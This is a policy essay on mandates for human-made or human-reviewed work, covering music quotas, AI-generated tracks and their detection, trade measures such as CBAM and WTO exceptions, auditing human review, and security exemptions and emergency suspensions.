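The regulator later found that four major stations were playing between 23 and 46 percent more French titles. It compared the stations before and after the cap, without a control group of stations that the cap did not affect. One drawback is that the cap does not apply to foreign songs, so stations could keep repeating foreign hits while spreading their French airtime over more titles. The number of French-language titles among the 100 most played rose from 33 in 2015 to 46 in early 2019, but French-language acts in the top ten fell from three to two.

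### Did the quotas lead people to make more?

It is harder to say whether France's quota led people to make more French music. Provendier and Victory heard that some stations had encouraged French-language recordings in genres that previously had none, but they had no measure of the effect on production and asked for a study. The quota's success varied by genre. The station Skyrock easily met its quota because French rap was thriving. In dance music, only 16 percent of the titles that stations received in 2018 were in French, and a Latin station had to change its format and play zouk, a Caribbean style that often has French lyrics.

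Research on film quotas is also mixed. Kyle and Niu cite Ren's comparison of films from 78 countries between 2000 and 2007, which found that quotas increased the variety of local films, and Masood's study of Brazilian cinemas, which found that a quota reduced the variety of foreign ones. Reserving a share for human-made work could likewise leave less room for unusual work made with AI.

### What counts as human-made?

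In November 2025 Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, ruled that key creative jobs in film and television earn credit towards Canadian status only if people hold them. Mondaq's *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach To AI In Canadian Content Certification* explains that a job filled by AI earns no credit but does not disqualify the production. If AI did three of ten equally weighted jobs and Canadians did the other seven, the programme would still score 70 percent. People may also use AI as a tool. The CRTC decided it did not have enough evidence for detailed rules, so it is unclear whether a writer who lightly edits an AI script counts as its writer.

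Hollywood's unions have sought to protect human work through rules on pay and consent. After a long strike, the Writers Guild of America won a three-year contract in 2023 under which AI could not count as a writer. Studios could not use AI text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, require a writer to use AI, or give a writer AI material without disclosing it. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a contract the same year that required studios to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica, and to pay for its use. Studios that wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a person had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The major studios negotiated together, so none of them gained an advantage over the others by agreeing. But neither contract reserved a share of films for human writers or actors, and productions not covered by the contracts were free to ignore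 them.

Music companies have mostly acted without any law. Australia's recording industry decided in August 2026 to bar tracks "wholly generated" by AI from the official charts, according to CP24's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* reports that the music shop Bandcamp has banned AI-generated music, while Apple Music relies on record labels and distributors to tag it. Deezer, a French streaming service, runs its own detector, labels the tracks it catches and leaves them out of its recommendations. BNN Bloomberg's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026) reports that several industry bodies launched a common labelling system in July and hope others will adopt it.

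### One song under two definitions

Suppose a Canadian writes a song's lyrics, has AI compose the melody, and uses a Canadian singer's cloned voice with the singer's consent. The song is probably eligible under the Australian chart rule because a person wrote the words, so AI did not generate all of it.

The answer under Canada's MAPL test depends on how the regulator, the CRTC, treats the voice. Its human-only rule covers films and television but not yet songs. It examined both AI and the definition of a Canadian song at a hearing in September 2025 (CRTC, *Transcription, Audience du 18 septembre 2025*, 2025). A year later, it launched a database of Canadian music that still refers users to MAPL (CRTC, 2026). The table applies MAPL to the song, assuming that the CRTC gives no credit for anything AI composes.

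| Part of the test | In this song | Credit if only a live singer counts | Credit if a licensed clone counts as the singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | AI composed it | No | No |
| Artist | Cloned voice of a Canadian | No | Yes |
| Performance | Nobody performed it live | No | No |
| Lyrics | A Canadian wrote them | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **1 of 4: not Canadian** | **2 of 4: Canadian** |

A definition based on the share of human work therefore has to specify how to count each contribution. Many listeners would say the voice matters most in a song like this, yet the singer only gave permission.

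France's quota would not protect human musicians from AI competition, because any song with French lyrics would qualify, whoever or whatever made it. A station could in principle fill its entire quota with AI songs in French, and the quota would still serve its purpose of defending the language.

### How much AI music do people hear?

Deezer, which publishes the most detailed figures, received about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025. In January 2026 the average was 60,000, or 39 percent of daily uploads, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). By April it was about 75,000, or 44 percent, and in July the share passed half for the first time, according to Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (2026).

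These percentages imply that Deezer received about 94,000 tracks a day that were not flagged as AI in January, and 95,000 in April. AI music was therefore adding to the supply of human music, with no sign in those months that it was replacing human work, although the unflagged tracks must include some AI music that the detector missed.

People listen to AI music far less than the number of uploads suggests. In April, AI tracks made up 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and the company attributed 85 percent of those to bots and other manipulation aimed at collecting royalties. Even at 3 percent, genuine listening to AI music would be less than half a percent of all streams. A quota that reserved 40 percent of Deezer's streams for human musicians would change nothing at present. The more immediate harm is to musicians' income, which rules against fraud address more directly. One American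 pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million in royalties by having bots play hundreds of thousands of AI songs.

People may listen to AI tracks more on services that recommend them. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 percent had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track among hundreds is not much, and the figure depends on Deezer's own detector, which the company also sells. But 74 percent of the music streamers surveyed thought they had no such tracks.

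### Supply, detection and paperwork

Critics of quotas say that governments can secure a supply of local work but cannot make anyone give it their attention. Radio is the best case for a quota, because listeners hear whatever the station plays unless they switch away. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters (CAB 2025) puts the natural level of listening to Canadian music at about 10 percent, far below the 35 percent that stations must play. The association wants a lower quota, so it has an interest in a low estimate. Still, bored listeners can now open a streaming app that has no quota. In Kyle and Niu's data, the stations that gained listeners were those that most strongly shifted French music away from peak hours.

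A regulator can try to influence what people watch and listen to, as well as what companies offer. The CRTC's rules of May 2026 will require broadcasters and streaming services to make Canadian work easy to find, promote it prominently and measure how much of it people consume, according to Mondaq's *The CRTC Releases Three New Policy Decisions*. Deezer already does something similar by keeping AI tracks out of its recommendations. Neither measure forces anyone to listen, and a regulator that set a minimum share of listening would hold companies responsible for their customers' choices.

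A quota for human-made work also depends on telling it apart from AI-made work, which may become impossible by ear. In a blind test of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97 percent could not distinguish AI music from human music. Software does better for now, but Deezer built its tool to recognise the output of popular generators such as Suno and Udio, and it may miss new or modified ones. Detectors can also hurt musicians by flagging human work. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of 95,000 human tracks a day, it would mislabel 950 of them daily. And no analysis of the sound can establish who wrote the lyrics. The Decoder cites a *Rolling Stone* investigation that found leading producers and songwriters hiding their use of AI generators for fear of a public backlash.

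The alternative is to ask for documents, as Canada does for nationality, but even that is a burden. According to a CRTC (2026) decision, UCB Media, a small Christian broadcaster, complained that checking the citizenship of each performer and songwriter took a great deal of staff time. Citizenship is at least recorded in passports and doesn't change from song to song, whereas nobody issues a certificate that a person composed a melody. A regulator could demand drafts and studio recordings, but AI can produce plausible drafts too, and a label could achieve hollow compliance by paying someone to put their name to a song they did not write. Random checks and heavy penalties for false declarations would deter some of this. They would work best on large labels, whose many employees might report a fraud, and worst on anonymous uploaders abroad. Applying the rule to foreign music also raises a question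 of trade law, since it would treat two identical recordings differently because of how they were made.

These difficulties are smaller for live work. If a theatre or concert hall had to reserve evenings for human performers, an inspector could see the people on stage, but not who wrote what they performed.

### Do listeners care who made it?

Perhaps human musicians will not need a quota, because audiences value knowing that a person made a work. An Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, reported by Wendel, gives this some support. In it, 80 percent of respondents wanted clear labels on AI music, including music that AI only helped to make. Among people who stream music, 60 percent wanted wholly AI-generated tracks kept out of the main charts, and 41 percent would like to filter them out. Respondents also distinguished between uses. While 45 percent accepted a favourite artist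 using AI to produce, mix or master tracks, 54 percent objected to one using it to create a full track with little human involvement.

Their behaviour is less clear. In the same survey, 61 percent of streaming users said they would listen to wholly AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points from a year earlier. In April 2026, "Celebrate Me" by IngaRose, a song made with Suno, reached number one on the American iTunes chart (Simpson, 2026, *Daily deliveries keep increasing*). Few people still buy music on iTunes, so this may not have taken many sales, and some buyers may not have known how the song was made.

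People can care whether a human made their music even if the blind test is right. Someone can want a letter from a friend rather than a machine's imitation, even if they could never tell the two apart. But people can act on such a preference only if they know which is which, so it gives human musicians little protection without reliable labels. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer plans to offer a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI music from searches. The number of people who use it will be better evidence of what they prefer than their answers to a pollster, although many people never change a setting even when they would prefer the alternative.

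If most listeners used the switch, human musicians would keep a large audience without a quota. Low use would not prove that listeners didn't care what happened to human music, because one person's choice of song makes almost no difference to whether musicians can earn a living. A listener could reasonably play whatever sounds good and still vote to reserve a share for people. In the survey, 69 percent thought that wholly AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. A poll asking whether they would accept fewer of their favourite songs on the radio to protect those livelihoods would be a fairer test of support for a quota.

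## Can trade rules stop foreign competitors from undercutting a mandate?

A mandate normally binds the firms in one country, but their customers may be free to buy from firms in another. Suppose a domestic insurer must have a person review each claim, so each claim costs $12 to handle. A foreign insurer selling policies in the same country lets software decide and spends $2 per claim. A $10 charge on each claim the foreign insurer handles there would raise its cost to $12 as well.

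The charge doesn't help the domestic insurer when it sells in a third country, where it still competes at $12 a claim against a rival's $2. Its government could refund $10 for each foreign claim, but taxpayers would then pay for the human review. World trade rules ban export subsidies for goods but not for services. The government could instead let the insurer automate foreign claims. That would save its foreign business but make it harder to argue that no machine should decide such claims.

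Even when the two insurers' costs and prices are equal, some customers will prefer the automated one if software settles a claim in three minutes and a person takes two days. A foreign insurer that pays the charge can also still operate without reviewers. That is acceptable if the aim is to protect insurers that employ reviewers from losing business. But if the aim is to give every patient a human reviewer, the charge only makes the automated policy more expensive, and the government would have to refuse entry to insurers that employ no reviewers.

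Either measure helps by cutting the share of competition that comes from outsiders, which in the earlier model had to stay below a third.

### The EU's carbon charge

The best working precedent for a border charge is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). European steelmakers and other heavy emitters must pay for the carbon dioxide they release. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser owe a similar amount for the emissions from making them. If the exporting country already prices carbon, the EU charges only the difference (Swissinfo, *How Europe's carbon border tax will change trade and climate policy*, 2026). The first quarterly price was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide (GMK Center, *The European Commission has published the first quarterly price for CBAM certificates*, 2026).

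Importers without verified emissions data pay according to default values. Fastmarkets' *European Commission publishes first CBAM certificate price* puts the cost under those defaults at €94.14 for a tonne of blast-furnace steel from Vietnam and €254.13 for a tonne from India. It forecasts much lower costs for importers who can verify their emissions. The defaults give exporters a reason to produce evidence that European officials could not easily collect themselves. A regulator could likewise charge a foreign insurer $10 for every claim the insurer could not show a person had reviewed.

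It is too early to say whether CBAM reduces emissions, since importers will not start buying certificates for 2026 until February 2027. The clearest effect so far is on other governments. Modern Ghana's *EU carbon border tax redraws rules for trade in carbon-heavy goods* quotes an analyst who says that China has expanded its carbon pricing and Turkey has launched a scheme that was years in the making. Both had other reasons to act, but a country that prices carbon itself keeps money that its exporters would otherwise owe the EU. A country that adopted a human-review rule would gain similarly, because its insurers would spend the money on local reviewers instead of a foreign charge.

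CBAM mostly covers raw materials, so an importer can avoid it by bringing in goods that have had a little processing abroad. To close this loophole, EU negotiators agreed in December 2026 to add 417 such products from 2028, which would raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*. A foreign firm could try to avoid a human-involvement mandate in a similar way, by selling a risk score and leaving the final decision to its customer.

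The agreement also targets resource shuffling, in which a producer sends its cleanest goods to Europe and sells the rest elsewhere. This lowers its bill but not its emissions. An insurer with people reviewing a fifth of its claims worldwide could similarly assign all those reviewers to the one country that requires human review. Patients there would get human reviewers, but the insurer might not hire any more of them.

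### Refusing entry

The United States has banned imports of goods made with forced labour since 1930. The original law made an exception for goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity, and officials seldom used the ban until Congress removed that exception in 2016. A 2021 law presumes that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour. An importer who disagrees has to trace the product back through its suppliers and prove otherwise, so the ban in effect also requires importers to check their supply chains.

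Customs officers have stopped thousands of shipments under the 2021 law, including goods from Malaysia and Vietnam that they suspected of containing materials from Xinjiang. This has changed what reaches American shops, but the number of stopped shipments doesn't measure how many people escaped forced labour, because producers can sell the same goods in countries that have no ban.

The EU's own ban on goods made with forced labour is due to apply from December 2027. It will cover goods made in the EU as well as imports, but European authorities will generally have to prove that forced labour took place. As with train crews, the burden of proof could decide many disputes about human review.

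The American government has also tried to close other countries' markets to goods made with forced labour. It investigated whether its trading partners ban such imports, and then imposed tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Proposes Additional Section 301 Tariffs On 13 Countries* (2026) reports. A government could use the same method to press other countries to refuse services from insurers without human reviewers, but few governments have enough economic power to do so.

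Aviation offers a precedent for services. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can keep a country's airlines out if its government does not. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses these rules as models for AI. The aviation rules work partly because aircraft have to land, and officials can then count the pilots.

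### Penalties in a trade agreement

A government can also write labour duties into a trade treaty and penalise breaches. A 2004 agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic did this badly. Unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala was failing to enforce its labour laws. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) recounts that a panel rejected the case in 2017 because it did not find that the failure had affected trade. A similar clause on human review could require a domestic insurer to show which customers it had lost because its foreign rival employed no reviewers.

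The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has a faster procedure for individual Mexican workplaces. Anyone can file a petition alleging that a factory denies its workers the right to organise or bargain collectively. American officials have 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. If Mexico confirms the violation, it has 45 days to correct the problem. If the governments can't agree, a panel of experts can hear the case. The United States may then withdraw the factory's tariff preferences or impose penalties, and after repeated violations it may refuse entry to the factory's products.

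American officials estimate that the procedure had benefited 42,000 workers by January 2025, through back pay, reinstatement and fair union elections. At a General Motors plant in Silao, workers formed an independent union and won an 8.5 percent pay rise. Of the 32 cases that had ended by August 2025, 11 led to a new union or a new or revised contract. But Mexico has more than five million manufacturing workers, and United Steelworkers, an American union, complains that they still earn about a tenth as much as their American counterparts. The United States also lost the first case to reach a panel, over a mine in Zacatecas (Kagan, 2024, *Mexico Prevails in First USMCA RRM Panel Decision*).

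The procedure can change particular workplaces quickly, mainly because workers know what happens there and have a reason to complain. A claims reviewer could similarly report that her employer gives her two seconds a case. An insurer that employs no reviewers has no reviewer to complain, although its other staff might.

A treaty's penalties last only as long as the treaty. According to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), the United States declined in July 2026 to extend the USMCA, which will expire in 2036 unless all three countries agree to extend it.

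### Identical products, different methods

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not treat imported products worse than "like" domestic ones. Two products are usually alike if they have the same physical properties and uses and compete for the same customers. By that test, two otherwise identical shirts are alike even if a manager scheduled the people who sewed one and a computer scheduled the people who sewed the other. But the rules have exceptions, and two disputes about animals show how a government can use them.

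In 1989 the United States passed a law banning shrimp from countries whose boats fished without devices that let sea turtles escape from the nets. Shrimp caught with and without the devices were the same product. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict imports to conserve turtles, but found that it had done so unfairly. The United States had insisted that other countries copy its programme, had refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat used the device, and had negotiated seriously with only some countries.

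The United States then agreed to accept any programme that protected turtles about as well, and tried harder to negotiate. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. The *Shrimp–Turtle* rulings therefore allow a country to treat identical products differently based on how they were made, provided it is flexible about how foreigners meet the standard.

*EC–Seal Products* concerned the EU's 2009 ban on most seal products, which it adopted because many Europeans thought commercial hunts cruel. Canada argued that Europe tolerated comparable suffering in its own slaughterhouses. In 2014 the Appellate Body held that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, and that the EU did not have to treat every similar moral problem the same way. The EU still lost on its exception for Inuit hunts, because in practice the exception gave Greenland's Inuit much better access to the market than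 Canada's. The EU then tightened the exceptions and kept the ban.

A government could defend a human-involvement mandate on either ground. If it says that human review protects patients' health, it will need evidence that review works. Trager and colleagues list what a WTO panel would weigh:

- how important the protected interest is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how far the measure restricts trade
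- whether a reasonable alternative would restrict trade less.

An exporter could cite studies in which human reviewers made decisions worse, or argue that a label saying "decided by software" would be enough.

If the government instead argues that a machine should not judge a person, accuracy matters much less. *Seal Products* suggests that a government can require human judgment in some cases without requiring it in all of them, but exceptions would be harder to defend. For example, a government that let domestic insurers automate their refusals of foreign patients' claims would have trouble explaining why the practice was immoral only when foreign insurers did it.

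A country's moral interest may also depend on whom the decision affects. In *Shrimp–Turtle*, the Appellate Body noted that the turtles migrated through American waters, and it left open whether a country may protect something entirely outside its territory. A country clearly has an interest in how a foreign insurer treats patients who live within its borders, but its interest is weaker when a foreign factory uses software to dismiss foreign workers.

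### When the import is a service

Most automated decisions that cross borders are services, such as checking a claim or screening job applicants. Services fall under a separate WTO agreement, which has similar exceptions for health and public morals and requires equal treatment only in sectors that a country has agreed to open.

Antigua tested those exceptions by challenging American laws against online gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the laws served to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking online bets on horse races. A human-involvement mandate with domestic exemptions could fail in the same way. If an American state required a foreign insurer to have a person review every refusal, but let employers' self-funded plans issue refusals automatically, the insurer would have a good argument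 that the law was not really about morals.

A government can apply the mandate to many foreign services through domestic regulation, without a border measure. A foreign insurer usually needs a licence to sell policies, and the regulator can make human review a condition of that licence. When a domestic insurer hires a foreign contractor to decide claims, the mandate still binds the insurer, wherever the contractor's computers are. Domestic regulation leaves the largest gaps for services that customers can buy online from unlicensed firms and for goods whose makers used automated decisions.

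Even a sound legal case may not settle a dispute. The WTO's Appellate Body has heard no appeals since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a country that loses before a panel can often leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. Some governments also invoke the security exception in trade law.

### What could an auditor prove?

An inspector can estimate a steel mill's emissions from its fuel purchases and furnaces, and the chemistry of steelmaking limits how much the owner can understate them. Forced labour leaves evidence such as guards, withheld passports and unpaid wages, and laboratory tests can indicate where cotton was grown. A letter refusing a claim doesn't show whether a person was involved, because a machine could produce the same letter, so an auditor has to examine how the claim was decided.

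| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of who opened each file, and for how long | Reviews too fast to be real | Whether a person read the file, or software wrote the log |
| Payroll records and site visits | How many cases the staff could have reviewed | Which cases they did review |
| Planted errors | Whether the process catches mistakes | Whether a person or a machine caught them |
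| Certification of the foreign regulator | That local officials have the power to inspect | Whether they use it against their own exporters |

Payroll records may be an auditor's most useful evidence. Suppose a foreign insurer reports that people reviewed 600,000 claims last year and spent 12 minutes on each. That is 120,000 hours, or full-time work for 75 people at 1,600 hours a year. If the auditor finds only 30 reviewers, they could have given 12 minutes to at most 240,000 claims. If there are 75, the records show only that the insurer could have done what it reports. The insurer might also present the same 75 people to auditors from two countries, so those auditors would need to share their findings.

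Planted errors work less well here than at catching idle reviewers. A good enough AI would also find the errors, so a perfect score is no evidence that a human reviewed the work.

Firms could make their logs harder to alter by sending the regulator a digital fingerprint of each entry as they create it. If someone changed the entry later, it would no longer match the fingerprint. This would prevent a firm from inventing a year of records just before an audit, but not from recording a false entry at the time of a review. Live video of a sample of reviews would be stronger evidence, but it would intrude considerably on reviewers' and patients' privacy.

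### A proposal to link AI rules to trade

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country's regulator to supervise its firms. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The organisation could eventually make these bans a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certification. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that the scheme could begin with a few major players.

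As membership grew, uncertified firms would have fewer third markets in which to undercut certified ones. No single country's border charge can achieve this. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, although it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.

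Their proposal concerns safety standards for the most capable AI systems. It does not require a person to make decisions, though members could add a standard that does. Such a standard would be difficult to apply, because an ordinary laptop may contain parts from dozens of firms that used AI to design, price or schedule something. No government appears to have proposed a border measure against decisions made without people. The nearest existing law is the EU's AI Act, which applies to some foreign developers but not to a foreign factory that sells shirts in Europe and uses AI to manage its workers in its own country.

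### Objections from trading partners

Exporters say that such measures are disguised protectionism, and sometimes they are right. The American tariffs over forced labour came after the Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs in February 2026. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes the forced-labour tariffs as part of an effort to rebuild the same tariff system on a new legal basis. CBAM also has mixed aims. Mondaq's *The World's First Carbon Border-adjusted Tax Enters Its Definitive Phase* (2026) calls it "not quite protectionist, but also not purely a climate change tax".

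A government can answer accusations of protectionism by giving foreign firms a way to avoid the trade measure. It should impose the same requirement on domestic firms, accept equivalent foreign rules and set any levy no higher than the difference in cost. Foreign firms may still undercut domestic ones, and the government has to accept that. Suppose the foreign insurer hires reviewers in a low-wage country, so human review raises its cost per claim from $2 to $5. It now complies and still undercuts the domestic insurer's $12. The measure has succeeded if its purpose was to have people decide claims, but a government that wanted to protect its own insurers will look for another reason to keep the foreign one out.

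Retaliation is a more practical obstacle. The United States has pressured other countries over their digital rules since 2025, as it pressured South Korea over its screen quota years earlier. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. In July 2026 he announced an investigation of European trade practices over what he called unfair fines on American technology firms, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. He also threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries that planned new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

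When American officials proposed new duties on the EU in November 2026, they gave excess manufacturing capacity as the reason, so these duties are not clear evidence of punishment for digital rules. But a tariff threat can work without being carried out, as Canada's retreat shows, and retaliation can cost a country far more than the charge offsets. If a country applies the $10 charge to ten million foreign-handled claims a year, it offsets a cost advantage of $100 million. If that country sells $20 billion of goods a year to the exporter's home country, a retaliatory tariff of 5 percent would cost $1 billion, and the car makers and farmers who faced it would object to paying for claims reviewers. A large bloc can withstand this pressure better than a single country, partly because it can threaten tariffs of its own.

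Poorer countries object that they have no say in standards they must pay to meet. India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised CBAM for imposing Europe's carbon price on them. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes a growing set of European rules that make exporting more expensive and leave late industrialisers with fewer choices. Some exporters could gain an advantage by investing in low-carbon production, according to the report, but this depends on affordable capital and energy, which many of them lack. The USMCA procedure is one-sided in another way, since the United States and Canada are not subject to it.

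A human-involvement mandate could treat poorer exporting countries better than a carbon charge does. They often lack the money to build a clean steel mill, but they have many educated people who could review claims for less than reviewers in rich countries. Automation threatens that advantage, and a rule requiring people would preserve some of it. How much they benefit depends largely on who counts as a qualified reviewer. If the importing country accepts only doctors with its own licence, few reviewers in Manila or Nairobi will qualify. A government could recognise equivalent foreign qualifications and use revenue from the charge to pay for small exporters' first audits.

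## What do security exemptions and emergency suspensions do to a mandate?

Some domestic competitors escape a mandate because the law exempts them. Legislators can permanently exempt a class of users, such as armies. Officials can grant waivers to one applicant at a time, as the US deputy defence secretary may under Directive 3000.09 and as the aviation regulator did for single-pilot Citations. Governments can also suspend the rule for everyone temporarily, usually during a war or disaster.

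Carve-outs, waivers and suspensions all restore the competitive penalty, though at different speeds. Suppose a market has ten firms and the earlier values hold (r = 6, c = 1 and v = 3). If two firms get a carve-out, each of the other eight loses about 1.3 a year for as long as the law lasts, which is less than the 2 each would lose without a mandate. After a first waiver, each firm still bound loses only 0.67, but the waiver gives the others a reason to apply. After a third, the remaining seven each lose 2, the same as with no mandate. A suspension frees all ten firms at once, so a firm that keeps its reviewers while the other nine delegate loses the full 6.

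### Security carve-outs in Europe

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private contractor therefore gets the same exemption as an army. According to EU Monitor, the exemption also covers AI output used in the EU only for national security.

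Under the Act, police who use facial recognition to look for a thief must normally have two people confirm a match. An intelligence service can use the same software to look for a spy without this check, unless another law requires it.

Recital 24 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives two reasons for the military exclusion. The EU treaty leaves national security to member states, and defence policy has a special character and is subject to international law. The Geneva talks have not produced a binding rule on human control of weapons, which makes the second reason less reassuring.

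The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI convention with a similar gap. Article 3.2 exempts activities "related to" the protection of national security interests, again regardless of who carries them out. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. The European Commission (2025) points out that such activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, and that the convention does not cover national defence.

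The convention's exemption for work "related to" national security is broader than the AI Act's exemption for systems used "exclusively" for it. A system that screens both visa applicants and suspected spies is not exclusively for national security, so the AI Act can apply to it. But a government could more easily argue that all of this screening is related to national security and therefore exempt from the convention.

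The word "exclusively" also limits the dual-use problem, in which a developer builds a system under the exemption and later sells it for civilian use. Suppose a company spends five years screening intelligence files with software that no person checks, then offers the software to employers to screen job applicants. The Act applies to the new use, so the company must add human oversight. But by then it has five years of revenue and experience from work that required no reviewers, while a rival that sold only to employers had to design for oversight from the start. A regulator cannot easily take away that head start.

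It can also be hard to tell whether a use is exempt. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, which includes much ordinary policing. It also argues that the exception contradicts earlier EU case law, so a future court ruling could narrow it.

### Who decides that security is at stake?

If a government can exempt itself by citing security, it has little reason to do so only for real threats. World trade law has had this problem for decades. One of its exceptions lets a country take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations".

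Russia relied on this exception after it restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods. From January 2016 Ukraine could not send goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail across the Russian border. When Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization, Russia replied that the panel hearing the case had no jurisdiction and should simply record that Russia had invoked the exception, according to the extracts in the WTO's *Russia* (2019). Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia were also claiming in other disputes that each state judges its own security.

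In April 2019 the panel rejected this argument, holding that the exception is "not totally 'self-judging'" (quoted in *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019). A panel can decide for itself whether there was a war or other emergency when the country acted. But Russia still won, because the panel found that its use of the exception was justified in the circumstances.

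A court could apply the same test to a human-involvement mandate, asking whether an emergency existed but leaving the government considerable freedom in how to respond. This would stop officials from treating ordinary commercial rivalry as an emergency, but it would do little to protect the mandate once a war had started.

A government with enough votes can change the law instead of relying on an exemption or emergency suspension. In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties on human oversight through a package to simplify its digital rules, without needing to claim an emergency.

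### Factory hours in the First World War

Britain suspended its limits on working hours in war factories when war broke out in 1914. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel 2014) reports that weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men, and that some worked more than 100. In early 1916, investigators found that most of the 1,326 women they surveyed in munition factories were working more than 60 hours a week, the normal legal limit for women.

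The government set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee in September 1915, 13 months into the war. The committee advised that the government might have to restrict hours in all the factories under its control, because competition often made it difficult for one employer to act alone. Half a century earlier, the Staffordshire potteries had given the same reason for wanting a law.

The committee also found that many of the extra hours were wasted. It concluded that men produced most in a week of 56 hours or less for very heavy work, about 60 for moderately heavy work and about 64 for light work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917). It also concluded that seven days' labour, including Sunday, produced only six days' output. It criticised employers who set overlong hours on the "baseless assumption that long hours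 mean high output".

A longer working week can add no output if people work more slowly throughout it. Pencavel describes output as hours multiplied by effort per hour, where effort falls as hours rise. In an invented example, a worker makes 120 − H parts an hour in a week of H hours. She makes 3,600 parts in 60 hours but only 3,500 in 70, the same as in 50.

In Pencavel's analysis of the committee's data, output rose in proportion to hours up to a threshold, and each extra hour beyond it added less. The long hours may therefore have produced some extra shells, though far fewer than the government would have expected. He warns that the samples were small enough to seem "almost anecdotal" to a modern economist.

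In January 1916 the committee recommended an average of no more than 65 to 67 hours a week for men and a maximum of 60 for women and young people. The Home Office adopted these limits that September. Overtime evidently remained a concern, since an MP asked in January 1918 what the government had done to reduce it (Hansard, 1918). In April 1918 the committee said that even the 1916 limits were too high.

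AI does not get tired, so these findings do not predict what would happen if a government suspended human review. But the government lifted the limit to raise output, then waited more than a year before studying whether this worked. A health ministry that let software refuse claims during an epidemic could make the same mistake if it measured how fast the software worked and ignored how many patients later won on appeal.

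### Truck drivers in the pandemic

American truck drivers must normally take ten hours off each day and finish driving within 14 hours of starting work. On 13 March 2020 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates their safety, issued its first national emergency declaration (Lockridge, 2022, *FMCSA Proposes More Narrow Scope for Emergency Waivers*). At first the declaration lifted a wide range of safety rules for drivers carrying emergency supplies, including rules on vehicle inspections and driving while ill. The underlying regulation provided 30 days of relief, but the FMCSA kept extending that relief and let it lapse on 15 October 2022, after 31 months.

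By 2022 the waiver lifted only the limits on driving time. Drivers could use it to carry medical supplies, vaccines, cleaning products, groceries, livestock and fuel. Routine deliveries did not qualify, even if a driver added a few boxes of masks to the load. But FMCSA's *Assessment of the Continued Need for COVID-19 Emergency Declaration* (2022) found that groceries and livestock had become the waiver's main uses, while trips with medical and sanitation supplies had fallen by almost half in nine months. Overdrive's *COVID-19 emergency hours of service declaration allowed to expire* (2022) reported that almost a third of readers of one trucking magazine had said earlier that year that they were still using it.

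A haulier that kept to the normal limits on driving hours might deliver groceries later than a rival that claimed the exemption. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, told the FMCSA that most of its members no longer needed the waiver and that some feared others would use it to evade the hours rules. A group representing independent drivers wanted more flexibility and cited the waiver as evidence that drivers could be trusted with it.

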